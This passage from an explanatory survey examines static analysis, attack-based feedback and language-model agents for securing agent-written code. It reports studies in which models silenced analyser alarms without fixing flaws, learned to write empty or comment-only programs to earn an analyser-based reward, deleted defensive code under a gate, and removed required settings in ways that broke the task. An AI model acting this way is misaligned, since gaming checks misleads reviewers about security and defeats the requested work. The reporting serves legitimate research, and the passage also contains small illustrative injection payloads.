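Most of the losses on BaxBench came from the false alarm about servers that accept connections from any network address, a setting that the task requires. Steering's prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the program had worked without feedback. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance.

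Removing the setting can even make an application look more secure. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that an attack could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because neither the attacks nor legitimate users could reach the server any longer.

Models don't always change the code that a scanner flags. Another Semgrep rule flags requests to web addresses that the program computes as it runs, and many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the behaviour in 53% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that a gate should remove alarms that contradict the task before they reach the model. They also suggest requiring the model either to fix each finding or to explain how the task justifies the flagged code.

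An agent may break the program by acting on a false alarm that a reviewer could have safely ignored. An analyser can therefore be precise enough to help a reviewer but still raise too many false alarms for automatic repair.

Full coding agents might avoid some of this damage because they can run tests, unlike the models in this study. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, gave analyser feedback to agents working on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in whole projects. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.2% of the tasks in a single run, but only 66.2% when it received findings between runs. Its score also fell by 6.7 points with self-criticism, so repeated revision may have caused more of the drop than the findings did. The three other models in the main experiment showed no clear change.

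### Why a falling alarm count can mislead

Lunghi and colleagues counted the working programs that raised no alarms and those that an independent judge considered secure. On RiskyPy, they tested three models without feedback and with each of four methods that used analyser feedback, making 12 comparisons. The number of working programs without alarms rose significantly in all 12, by 12 to 48 points. The number of working programs the judge considered secure rose significantly in only two, both for DeepSeek.

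For DeepSeek with Steering, the share of working programs without alarms rose by 47.1 points, from 10.0% to 57.1%, while the share of working and secure programs rose by 11.9 points. Much of the difference is probably because about half of the working programs that the analysers had flagged were already secure, so removing those alarms couldn't make them safer.

In other cases, the alarm disappeared but the program stayed insecure, as with `sh -c` in the example. This happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases on RiskyPy, depending on the model. These figures are upper limits on how often the model silenced an alarm without fixing the flaw, because some of these programs may have had a different flaw that Semgrep never flagged.

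A stronger model shows the same divergence. Kadam let Claude Opus 5.5 revise its programs using up to three findings per round, and kept a revision only if it passed the tests available to the model and reduced the number of findings. For comparison, Kadam also had the model write four independent programs and used the same analysers to pick the best one that passed the tests:

| Method | Programs with a security alarm | Working and secure, CWEval | Working and secure, BaxBench |
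|---|---|---|---|
| one attempt | 42.7% | 74.9% | 58.5% |
| analyser feedback, four calls | 13.8% | 79.9% | 61.5% |
| best of four attempts | 31.2% | 78.2% | 60.5% |

The alarm figures come from a separate set of 470 tasks. Feedback removed two thirds of the alarms, but the gains on the other two benchmarks, which run tests or attacks, were within the margin of error. Feedback did clearly improve two smaller models' scores on BaxBench, by 5 to 6 points, but picking the best of four attempts helped them at least as much. Using an analyser to choose between programs may therefore help about as much as using it to tell a model what to change, with less risk that a revision breaks something.

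### FALCON: feedback from attacks

FALCON, the repair method by Le and colleagues, bases its feedback on what the program does when attacked. For the example, it would work roughly like this:

1. A language model acting as the attacker writes a probe, a short script that calls `export()` as an administrator with a folder name such as `x; echo CANARY`. The probe doesn't state what should happen.
2. FALCON rejects the probe if it replaces `export()` with its own code or performs the dangerous operation itself. On SusVibes, such checks and a similar one after the run removed 11% of probes.
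3. FALCON runs the probe in a sandbox that intercepts any command and records it in a trace, a log of what the program did.
4. A verifier looks for signs of a successful attack. The trace contains the attacker's text in a shell command without quotes, so a fixed rule for command injection reports a violation.
5. The agent receives the probe, the trace and the reason, and revises the code.

FALCON has 21 such rules, and a language model judges the traces they can't settle. One rule checks for access by someone the task doesn't authorise. It could catch the deleted administrator test, which taint analysis misses, if the task description states that only administrators may export folders.

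To compare this with other feedback, Le and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini five rounds to write and repair programs for the 119 tasks in CWEval. Tests that no feedback method had access to measured how many programs were both working and secure:

| Source of feedback | Rise in programs that the source accepted | Rise in working and secure programs |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
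| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| a model judging the source code | 16.0 points | none |
| a model writing security tests with expected results | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

CodeQL's feedback added eight working and secure programs, and FALCON's added 30. CodeQL's gain was slightly larger when measured by the hidden tests than by CodeQL itself, so there is no sign that the model learned to avoid its warnings without fixing the flaws. More likely, CodeQL's feedback helped less because it identified too few flaws to repair. In a separate test of programs for the same tasks, CodeQL flagged only about a third of the insecure cases.

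By contrast, the judge of source code accepted many more programs after five rounds, but the programs did no better overall on the hidden tests, because losses in C++ and Go cancelled out the gains in Python.

FALCON's developers ran this comparison, and its traces resemble the evidence that CWEval's tests use. Still, they report writing the 21 rules from the CWE descriptions without tuning them to the benchmarks, and a gain of 25 points is too large to dismiss. FALCON's main limitation is that it finds only the flaws its probes trigger, so a program that passes every probe may still be flawed. When GPT-5.4 wrote one probe per task, FALCON found a violation in 20% of the tasks, and with 10 to 20 probes per task the share rose to 40%.

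The gains were also much smaller for coding agents in whole projects. On SusVibes, FALCON raised the share of tasks with working and secure code by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, the share rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. Unlike a static check, FALCON has to run the program, so it needs a secure sandbox and a project that already works well enough to attack.

### Static analysis as a training reward

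Feedback can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many programs, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes programs with high rewards more likely. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, present REAL, a method that takes part of the reward from static analysis:

*r* = α *r*(quality) + (1 − α) *r*(function)

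Here *r*(quality) is 1 if the analyser raises no alarms and 0 otherwise, *r*(function) is the share of ordinary tests that the program passes, and α sets their relative weight. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

The tests are essential because in early experiments that rewarded only the absence of alarms, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. Even in the later experiments, after training with that reward, 93% of the smallest model's programs on one benchmark passed the analyser but only 7% worked. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), which uses a learned detector, also rewards programs of a normal length, since empty code would always count as safe. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses Bandit's findings to reduce the reward for programs that pass their tests.

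Rewarding a model only for passing tests is risky too. On a set of database tasks, the share of the largest model's programs that passed the analyser fell from 88% to 6% after training on ordinary tests alone. Adding static analysis to the reward can therefore help. But with α = 0.5, a working program whose alarm was silenced without fixing the flaw gets the full reward of 1, the same as a secure program, while a working program that still raises an alarm gets only 0.5.

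Le and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using different security rewards alongside the ordinary tests. They then measured the share of working and secure programs with hidden tests:

| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| static analysis (REAL) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| a model trained to score security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
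| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| static analysis and the scoring model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| static analysis and FALCON | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| the scoring model and FALCON | 52.0% | 77.3% |

For the smaller model, the reward from static analysis kept rising during training while the results on hidden tests began to fall. Adding the scoring model didn't help, perhaps because it left similar gaps. Adding FALCON helped considerably, and the two together scored higher than FALCON alone, by 8 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. Static analysis evidently contributed something that FALCON's fixed probes had missed.

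### One tool as both teacher and examiner

Yao and colleagues used the same analyser to train their models and to grade the security of the results. Judged by the analyser and ordinary tests, their 3-billion-parameter model wrote acceptable code for 60.4% of the tasks. When Le and colleagues used REAL to train a model of the same family and size on the same dataset, but graded it with hidden security tests, the figure was 38.8%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were much closer, 61.6% and 57.1%. The studies used different training algorithms, so the difference in grading may not explain the whole gap.

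Lunghi and colleagues found a similar gap without any training, after at most five rounds of feedback. Together, the two studies suggest that an analyser's findings can help a model write more secure code, but that the same analyser is a poor measure of the improvement. Changes made in response to its alarms can make the code harder to attack or only stop the alarms, and the analyser counts both as improvements.

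Checking repairs with a different static analyser may not be enough. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, used CodeQL to check programs from PromSec, which repairs code to satisfy another analyser, Bandit. CodeQL raised no alarm on 98.5% of the programs, but 60% of them didn't run and only 13.3% passed tests of both function and security. PromSec used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a current model would probably break far fewer programs, but a static analyser could still pass one that doesn't work.

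Whoever checks a repair also has to notice when it removes existing protection. In an experiment Kadam describes, a model repeatedly revised its own code. Adding a static-analysis gate raised the rate of hidden degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%, and the gate's rules didn't detect that the model had deleted defensive code.

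## Do language models find what the graphs miss?

A language model can read a program without building a graph of it, so it might notice flaws that no taint query describes. OpenAI relies on this ability in Codex Security, an agent that searches whole projects for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains why the agent doesn't start from a scanner's list of alarms. SAST, or static application security testing, is the industry's name for static analysis that looks for security flaws.

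### Checks that don't do their job

OpenAI argues that the hardest vulnerabilities usually involve a check that doesn't guarantee what the rest of the program relies on. An analyser can establish that data passes through a sanitizer, but usually not whether the sanitizer suits where the data ends up.

Suppose an agent tries to repair `export()` like this:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
if ";" in name:
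    return
cmd = make_cmd(unquote(name))
```

The function `unquote()` decodes URL-encoded characters, so it turns `%3B` into a semicolon. An attacker can encode the semicolon twice, as `%253B`. The web framework decodes this once, to `%3B`, which passes the check for semicolons, and `unquote()` then produces the semicolon. A query that counts any comparison with a semicolon as a sanitizer would miss the flaw. A stricter query would catch it but also flag programs whose checks work.

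OpenAI's real example is CVE-2024-29041, a flaw in Express, a framework for building web servers in JavaScript. Applications often compare a redirect address with a list of approved sites before sending the visitor there. Because of how Express encoded the address and how it was then interpreted, some malformed addresses got past common versions of this check. The path from the request to the redirect was easy to trace, but it was hard to work out whether the check still worked after the encoding.

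Codex Security tries to break such checks. It can extract the few lines that transform an input and run them on many test values. It can also use Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, or attempt a complete attack in a sandbox.

OpenAI gives three reasons for not starting from a scanner's report. The report may lead the agent back to places the scanner has already searched. It may contain wrong assumptions about what is safe, which the agent confirms or dismisses instead of investigating afresh. Starting from the report also makes it harder to measure what the agent found by itself, though this matters more to OpenAI than to a user who only wants the flaws found. OpenAI sells the agent, and its post includes no detection rates. OpenAI also recommends scanners for known patterns and simple flows, so its disagreement with their makers is narrower than the post's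 title suggests.

Models can also miss a flaw when the code contains a check that doesn't work. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) describes a TypeScript project whose redirect check let through addresses beginning with `//`, which browsers treat as links to a different site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the code as safe, relying on the variable's name, `pathname`. With a more detailed prompt, written with a security researcher's help, the same model found the flaw.

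### Snyk's comparison

The usual argument for a scanner is that it gives the same answer every time, covers every path that fits its rules, and costs little to run. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), who all work for Snyk, compared the scanner Snyk sells, Snyk Code, with several agents.

Their benchmark, VulnBench 2.0, contains 108 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source web applications. A tool gets credit only if it names the right kind of flaw and, in most cases, locates both the source and the sink to within two lines. The best agent under this rule was Claude Code's built-in security review, running Claude Opus 5 at a high effort setting:

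| | Snyk Code | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| flaws found, of 108 | 89 | 85 |
| flaws the other tool missed | 16 | 12 |
| kinds of flaw the other tool missed | 6 open redirects, 3 cross-site scripting, 2 path traversals, 2 prototype pollutions, 3 others | 3 cross-site scripting, 5 injections, 2 mass assignments, 2 others |
| found within one file, of 46 | 40 | 32 |
| found across files, of 62 | 49 | 53 |
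| findings reported | 425 | 114 |
| time for all 20 applications | 8 minutes | about 5.6 hours |
| cost of running the model | none | about $165 |

An open redirect sends visitors to a site the attacker chooses. Prototype pollution changes a template that many JavaScript objects share. Mass assignment lets a request set fields that users shouldn't control, such as `is_admin`.

The difference between Snyk Code's 89 flaws and the agent's 85 is too small to mean much. But together they found 101, and the five other agent configurations scored under the same rule found no flaws beyond those. The best pair of agents found 89 between them, as many as Snyk Code found alone.

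Snyk Code's findings would take longer to check. Most of those that matched no known flaw were of kinds the benchmark doesn't cover, including 195 passwords or keys written into the code, and many of these may be real. Among the kinds the benchmark covers, 69% of Snyk Code's findings matched a known flaw, compared with 81% of Claude Code's. The cost comparison also leaves out the price of a Snyk licence.

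### How much the agent's instructions matter

Much of Snyk Code's advantage came from Claude Code's instructions, not from any inability of the model. Under those instructions, the built-in review does not report regular expressions that an attacker can make extremely slow, and it reports open redirects and prototype pollution only when the model is extremely confident. Of the benchmark's 20 flaws of these three kinds, Snyk Code found 18 and Claude Code found 9.

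Tal and colleagues then replaced the built-in review with a general audit prompt and ran the same model on 19 of the applications. It found 16 of the 20. It found 93 of the 105 flaws of all kinds, compared with 87 for Snyk Code, and the two together found 98. The new prompt also cut the cost by more than a third. This was a single run, but it suggests that a company could change which tool finds more flaws by editing a prompt.

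OpenAI's own agent, Codex Security, did badly under the two-line rule. With the GPT-5.6 Sol model, it pointed to the right file for 80 flaws but received credit for only 34. It often reported the start of a function instead of the dangerous line a few lines further down. A developer would probably still find the problem, so 34 understates how much the agent noticed. GPT-5.6 Luna received credit for 45 flaws at about a thirty-fifth of the cost.

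The agents also reported at least seven real vulnerabilities that were missing from both the answer key and Snyk Code's results. Codex Security reported all seven. In six of them, data passes through third-party code, and in four, data passes from the server into the user's browser. Taint analysis often fails to follow data across these boundaries.

This evidence doesn't settle OpenAI's claim about the hardest flaws. Every flaw in the answer key has a marked path from a source to a sink, which suits a scanner. Only three concern what a user is allowed to access or change. Claude Code found all three and Snyk Code found none, as we would expect if OpenAI is right, but three cases are very few.

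The benchmark also doesn't measure how well the tools would do on ordinary agent-written code. Some of the flaws were already in the applications, and Snyk's researchers planted others using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They didn't record which flaws were planted. Even the flaws that models wrote were deliberate, unlike the mistakes an agent makes while trying to write good code.

The planted flaws may have favoured either the models or Snyk Code. Models might recognise their own patterns, while some of the prompts used to plant flaws included examples from a Snyk database. Five of the applications had also appeared in Snyk's product demonstrations. Without those five, Snyk Code still led by 74 to 72.

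### What happens when an agent gets the scanner's report

Tal and colleagues also tested starting with static analysis, which OpenAI advises against. At a medium effort setting, Claude Code found 81 flaws alone and 80 when it had to run Snyk Code first. Snyk Code's report did not narrow the agent's search much, but it did not help the agent find more flaws either.

All 80 flaws were among the 85 that Claude Code had found at high effort without the scanner. So the agent's report included none of the 16 flaws that only Snyk Code had caught in the main comparison, even though the agent should have received them. The agent was still following the review instructions that exclude or restrict some kinds of flaw, which probably explains some of the omissions. Running the two tools separately and merging their lists worked much better than asking the agent to consider the scanner's results.

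### Would the agent find the same flaws again?

Snyk Code gave identical results in three runs of VulnBench 2.0, but each agent ran only once. A smaller study from the same company, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), measured how much agents' results vary by running five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects.

Snyk Code's own findings were the answer key. Its perfect score therefore shows only that it repeated itself, and the models' scores show how far they agreed with it. The repeatability figures are more useful:

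| | Findings | In all five runs | In only one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| matched a Snyk Code finding | 158 | 134 | not given |
| did not match | 161 | 22 | 80 |

The models were fairly consistent about flaws that Snyk Code had also found, but half of their additional findings appeared only once. Some of these may be real, so a single run could miss flaws that another would catch. Running the agent several times and merging the results would find more flaws, but also cost more and produce more false alarms.

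Variation between runs matters more for a gate than for an occasional audit. If a model detects a flaw in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, an agent that submits the same code three times has a 49% chance of passing the gate at least once. A deterministic scanner would give the same result each time.

A finding that every run reports can still be wrong. In one project, a function called `dbQuery()` only printed its input and never contacted a database. All 25 model runs wrongly reported an SQL injection there, and Snyk Code didn't. In another project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that was probably real and that Snyk Code had missed. The models also tended to report one or two examples of a repeated mistake and miss the rest, whereas a scanner lists every place that matches its rule.

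### Using models to filter alarms

Perhaps the simplest combination is to run a scanner and ask an agent which of its alarms are false. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) gave agents the scanner's message and access to the code.

One of their examples shows why this can work. A Java program stores an attacker's text in a table under `keyB` and fixed text under `keyA`, then runs a command containing the value from `keyA`. CodeQL and Semgrep raise an alarm because they don't distinguish the two entries, but a reader can see that the attacker's text never reaches the command. The best agent handled such cases by opening other files, reading settings and calculating whether a branch could ever run.

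This program comes from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 artificial Java tests that people wrote to evaluate scanners. Four scanners together flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. After the best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, filtered the alarms, 6.3% of the safe programs were still flagged.

But the same agent dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws (22%). It dismissed only about 1% of the SQL injections and 2% of the command injections, but 77% of the weak encryption flaws and 85% of the weak hashing flaws. This agent is therefore much safer for filtering alarms about injection than alarms about cryptography.

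The trade-off is clearer on 50 CodeQL alarms from real Java projects, which people had written. All three agents in this table used the same framework, OpenHands. The totals differ slightly because a few runs did not finish:

| Model | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

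GPT-5 removed 93% of the false alarms but also discarded two thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek Chat discarded none of the real flaws but left most of the false alarms in place. Any filter therefore needs to be judged on both the false alarms it removes and the real flaws it discards. The samples were small and the models date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold today.

An agent did much better on 50 alarms from recent C and C++ projects. It dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and only one of the 28 real ones. With a single prompt, the same model dismissed only 8 of the 22, even when Xiong and Zhang gave it all the files the agent had opened, so the agent's advantage evidently came from investigating step by step. However, more than half of the false alarms were about supposedly unused variables, and it is easier to determine whether a variable is used than whether an attacker can get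 past a check.

Results are much worse on SastBench, Feiglin and Dar's benchmark, which mixes 299 groups of code locations from published vulnerabilities with 2,438 groups of Semgrep findings from the same projects. After filtering this mix, the best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept 58% of the real flaws. Only 17% of what it kept was real, compared with 11% before filtering. It scored 0.148 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

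SastBench differs somewhat from the task of filtering a scanner's findings. Its real flaws come from public reports rather than from the scanner, and Feiglin and Dar assume that nearly all the Semgrep findings are false without checking each one. Simple classifiers that never explored the projects scored up to 0.26 on a quarter of the data, perhaps because the reported flaws and the Semgrep findings look different. Even so, the low scores are a reason not to expect results from artificial tests to carry over to real projects.

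Xiong and Zhang report an average cost of 15 cents per alarm for their best agent on the OWASP tests. At that rate, using the agent to filter the 119 changes a day that CodeQL flagged in the earlier example would cost about $18, instead of taking 20 hours of someone's time. But filtering can't catch the 33 flawed changes a day that CodeQL let through, and any real flaw the agent dismisses adds to that number.

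### Giving the model a slice

A model may miss a flaw because it is buried in irrelevant code. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, use a code property graph to cut the code down first:

1. A language model reads the code and writes a Joern query for a path that might be dangerous.
2. Joern runs the query and finds the other variables used on the same lines.
3. A backward slice adds the code that can affect the path or those variables.
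4. A second model reads the slice and decides whether it is vulnerable.

The slices removed 68% to 91% of the code. One slice reduced an 85-line function from a Linux wireless driver to 18 lines. The function checked that a packet's length fitted into a buffer, but then used the length plus an offset. This is the kind of inadequate check that OpenAI has in mind. The repair changed only one condition. The slice puts the check and the later use close together, so a model is more likely to detect the mismatch.

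The method covers only memory errors and related number errors, and its results depend heavily on the code:

| Test programs | Was the same collection used in training? | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormAI, C programs written by language models | yes | 81% | 81% |
| PrimeVul, functions from open-source projects | yes | 73% | 45% |
| SVEN, functions from open-source projects | no | 60% | 95% |
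| code with flaws published in 2025 | no | 60% | 64% |

Accuracy is the share of programs the system labelled correctly. About half of each set is vulnerable, so guessing would give roughly 50%. The system did best on model-written programs, but it had trained on others from the same collection, so this doesn't show that such programs are easier to check. The model-written programs were also standalone programs from older models, not changes an agent made to a project.

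Many of the errors come from the query. Three security experts examined 25 cases that the system had labelled wrongly. The query targeted the wrong kind of flaw in 40% of them and left out important context in another 32%. The second model can't detect a flaw if the slice doesn't contain the relevant code.

### Letting the model write the slice

A model can also produce the slice itself. *SLICEMATE* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses three agents and no dependence graph. The first writes a slice, following calls into other functions, the second checks it for missing or unnecessary lines, and the third corrects it. This works even on code that doesn't parse, which a graph-based slicer may be unable to handle.

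Chang and colleagues tested a language-model slicer on 2,200 Java and Python programs from public collections, for which people had marked the correct slices. They report a gain in accuracy over the best older slicer of up to 22% in one passage and up to 63% in another, where they emphasise large programs. A slice of a large program cost about 15 cents with GPT-4o.

A language model may invent a statement because it writes the slice as new text, whereas a graph-based slicer selects lines from the program. If the model added `shlex.quote()` to the slice of `export()`, a reviewer would think the command injection was already fixed. The correcting agent in SliceMate has instructions to reuse only code from the original program, but it may not follow them. Software could enforce the rule by comparing each line with the original program, or by restricting the model's output to lines it contains.

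Neither safeguard would detect a line missing from a model's slice, which is the more serious error for a security check. A slice from a complete graph can rule out a source, but a model's slice may omit one by mistake.

### Graph analysis as a tool for the agent

Another approach lets the agent request particular facts as it needs them. *APG* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 38 operations on graphs of C and C++ programs, such as finding the chain of calls between two functions or tracing where an argument goes. The agent chooses an operation, and a model turns the request into a database query. The system checks that the query is valid and matches the agent's goal, runs it, and returns the evidence.

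This avoids OpenAI's first two objections, because the agent starts with its own question instead of a list of alarms. To investigate `export()`, it could ask what calls `run()` and then whether a test comes before each call. But Zhong and colleagues point out that an empty answer may mean that the graph is incomplete or that the query was for the wrong thing.

Their experiment tested GPT-4o on repairing 812 known bugs from existing C and C++ projects. On one set of 277 bugs, the agent's first repair worked 32.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% when it received a ready-made selection of graph data. The ready-made selection also required about ten times as much input text. Without a catalogue explaining what the graphs mean, 68% of the agent's queries were invalid and the repair rate fell to 4.8%. These were mostly ordinary bugs that someone had already reported, so the results don't show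 that the operations would help an agent discover vulnerabilities.

### Writing queries and proving the hits

In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) have models study known vulnerabilities and write graph queries to find similar ones. The queries then run on a whole project without a model. Finally, an agent tries to exploit each hit that the system decides to pursue.

The queries are deliberately broad. Antiproof doesn't build a dependence graph. It reports any dangerous operation that a chain of calls connects to code an attacker can reach, without tracing whether the attacker's data reaches that operation. It can also add links that ordinary data-flow analysis misses. In the remote-login program telnetd, for example, one part of the code stored a user name in an environment variable and another read it back. Antiproof connected the two through the variable's name.

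Such a broad search raises many false alarms, so the proof has to be strict. To test for code execution, a small trusted program creates a script that writes a secret value to a file when run. The agent has to attack the running software over the network and make it run that script. If the secret appears in the file, the attack worked, whatever the agent claims. Like FALCON, this test requires a sandbox that can run the software.

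An attack can also test whether a repair is good enough. Four weeks after the telnetd flaw became public, someone disclosed a second flaw that bypassed the first repair. A taint query that treated the new check as a sanitizer would have reported no flaw in the repaired code.

Of 66 known vulnerabilities in open-source projects, CodeQL found 6, Semgrep found 17, and agents that read the code directly found 37 to 39 on average. Antiproof found between 59 and 64, depending on the model. These figures may overstate its advantage, because Shakevsky and colleagues had collected more than 400 vulnerability reports from the same projects to study common patterns. The agents also had only 30 minutes per project.

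When Antiproof used Joern's normal data-flow search instead of its own broad one, it found only 46 of the 66, though a time limit may partly explain the lower count. The broad search produced about 16 times as many candidates. That is too many for people to check, so the broad search makes sense only because an agent can do most of the checking.

The results on new vulnerabilities are harder to dismiss. In a scan of 50 widely used open-source projects with 136 million lines of code, the queries produced 17,574 hits, and the agents proved 510 of them exploitable. The whole scan cost $2,828. The researchers selected 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, which had led to 12 entries in the public CVE catalogue by publication.

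These were established projects rather than new code from agents, but the results show that models and graphs together can find flaws that years of other checks had missed. Antiproof's queries don't yet cover cross-site scripting. The other 17,064 hits remained unproven but could still be harmful.

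## Could a static check ever guarantee that code is safe to run?

All the analysers described so far miss flaws, raise false alarms or do both. Better rules and library models reduce these errors, but a short proof shows that no analyser can eliminate both kinds for every program.

### Why no analyser can be perfect

Imagine an analyser for command injection that always finishes, never misses a flaw and never raises a false alarm. Someone gives it this variant of the example:

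```python
def export():
    name = request.args["name"]
    compute()
    run(make_cmd(name))
```

Here `compute()` can be any calculation that leaves `name` and the shell alone. If it finishes, the attacker's text reaches the shell. Otherwise the last line never runs and the program is harmless. A perfect analyser would therefore raise an alarm if and only if `compute()` finishes, which would tell us whether any given calculation ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every calculation, so a perfect analyser can't exist.

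For any particular analyser, we can even write down a program that it gets wrong:

```python
def export():
    name = request.args["name"]
    if analyser(this_program) == "safe":
        run(make_cmd(name))
```

A program can contain a copy of the analyser and run it on the program's own text. It can then do something unsafe if the analyser answers "safe" and something harmless if the analyser raises an alarm. Either answer would be wrong, so the analyser can avoid a wrong answer only by never answering.

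Rice's theorem extends the result from command injection to all program behaviour. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can always tell which is which. The theorem doesn't apply to a program's text, and checking whether a file contains `shell=True` is easy.

Nobody would write either of these programs for a real purpose. The theorem shows that every analyser fails on some program, but not that it fails on the programs agents write. In *Of compiler warnings discussions*, Cuoq (2013) argues that useful sound analysers are possible because people aren't interested in arbitrary programs and can tolerate an occasional false alarm. That seems right, though Cuoq's examples are all C programs that do one thing at a time.

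### Aliases and overlapping brackets

Most analysers avoid the problem posed by `compute()` by assuming that every path through the control-flow graph can run. This assumption causes some false alarms, and even with it, two questions that taint analysis depends on have no general solution.

One such question is whether two names refer to the same object, as `job` and `task` did in an earlier example. William Landi showed in 1992 that no algorithm can always answer this exactly for a language with `if` statements, loops, memory that the program requests as it runs, and recursive structures such as linked lists. Ramalingam gave simpler proofs in *The undecidability of aliasing* (1994).

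The result covers two versions of the question. The first is whether two names *may* refer to the same object on some path. No algorithm answers this correctly every time, although one that tried longer and longer paths would eventually confirm every true "yes". The second is whether they *must* refer to the same object on every path, and no algorithm can confirm all the true cases, even with unlimited time. A security check sometimes needs the second answer. For example, if a program sanitizes `job.cmd` and then runs `task.cmd`, an analyser can dismiss the alarm only if the two names always refer to the same object.

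The other question is whether data can flow between two points when the analyser keeps both function calls and the fields of objects apart. Calls and returns have to match like brackets, and so do writes and reads of a field. Write [cmd for storing a value in the field `cmd` and ]cmd for reading it back. In the earlier example, `fill(task, name)` stores the attacker's text in `task.cmd`, and the caller reads it after the function returns. The path has these labels:

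(₁ [cmd )₁ ]cmd

Both pairs match, but they overlap instead of nesting. Reps proves in *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis* that no algorithm can find exactly the paths on which both kinds of bracket match. An algorithm can check one kind by keeping a stack of open brackets. With two kinds that overlap freely, it needs two stacks, and a machine with two stacks can simulate any computer, so Turing's problem applies here too.

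Zhang and Su (2017) note in *Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis via Linear Conjunctive Language Reachability* that many practical analyses instead solve the problem with one kind of bracket, which is solvable. These analyses match either the calls or the fields exactly and approximate the other.

### Soundiness

An approximation can still be sound if it always errs towards raising an alarm. Most practical tools don't do this consistently. Livshits and colleagues write that they know of no realistic whole-program tool that avoids deliberately unsound choices (*In Defense of Soundiness*, 2015).

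They call such tools "soundy". A soundy analyser has a sound core, which considers every branch and every data flow for most of the language. It then ignores a few features that are hard to analyse:

| Language | Features that analysers commonly ignore |
|---|---|
| Java | reflection, code loaded while the program runs, native code (machine code from outside Java) |
| JavaScript | `eval`, `with`, fields whose names the program computes |
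| C and C++ | converting other values into pointers, the jumps `setjmp` and `longjmp` |

For example, an analyser may treat `eval`, which runs text as code, as if it did nothing, unless the analyser can work out the text in advance. Developers of these tools could handle `eval` soundly by assuming that it might do anything, but then almost every value after the call would look dangerous, and the analysis would become too imprecise and too slow to use.

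These features are common. According to Livshits and colleagues, nearly all JavaScript programs above a certain size contain a call to `eval`. They want researchers to state which features an analysis ignores and to measure how much those omissions matter for the programs they test.

They also think that security analyses can tolerate unsoundness. This is reasonable for a tool that helps people look for flaws, because every flaw it finds is a gain, but it is much less reassuring for a check that decides whether code may run. If an agent uses `eval` to let customers write their own filters, the analyser may skip the most dangerous line in the program and report nothing, just as it would for a program without flaws.

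### Refusing whatever can't be proved safe

A gate can avoid these silent misses by refusing any program unless it can show that the flaw is absent. Such a conservative gate still can't be perfect, but its only mistakes are refusals of safe programs.

| What the analyser meets | A typical bug finder | A conservative gate |
|---|---|---|
| `eval` on unknown text | ignores it | refuses the program |
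| a call with an unclear target | follows the likely targets | considers every possible target or refuses |
| a library function without a model | guesses | assumes the worst |
| the time limit | reports what it has found so far | refuses the program |

Aviation already uses this standard. Under DO-333, a formal methods supplement to the rules for aircraft software, a sound method "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true" (quoted in Chapman, *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*).

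The usual theory behind such methods is abstract interpretation. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges*, presents it as a way to make the necessary approximation precise. The analyser runs the program on descriptions of values in place of the values themselves. For command injection, two descriptions are enough: "fixed text" and "may contain an outsider's text". The analysis of `export()` would go like this:

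1. `request.args["name"]` gives `name` the description "may contain an outsider's text".
2. Joining it to fixed text gives the same description, so `cmd` gets it too.
3. Where two branches meet, a variable keeps "may contain an outsider's text" if it had that description in either branch.
4. In a loop, the analyser repeats the steps until no description changes. This always ends, because there are only two descriptions and a variable can only move from the first to the second.
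5. The shell accepts only "fixed text", so the gate refuses the program.

The result is the same with `compute()` in the middle. The analyser doesn't check whether the calculation finishes, so it may refuse a program that could never have reached the shell, which does no harm. Unless somebody adds a third description for checked names, the gate would also refuse a program that correctly checks the name against a list of folders, which is a real drawback.

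Having code rejected may be less of a problem when the author is an agent. A person who has to rewrite working code to satisfy a checker will look for a way to switch it off, whereas an agent can try another version in seconds. But the feedback experiments showed that agents sometimes break code when they rewrite it to satisfy an analyser, so a conservative check should be combined with good tests of whether the program still works.

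### Languages that make the proof easier

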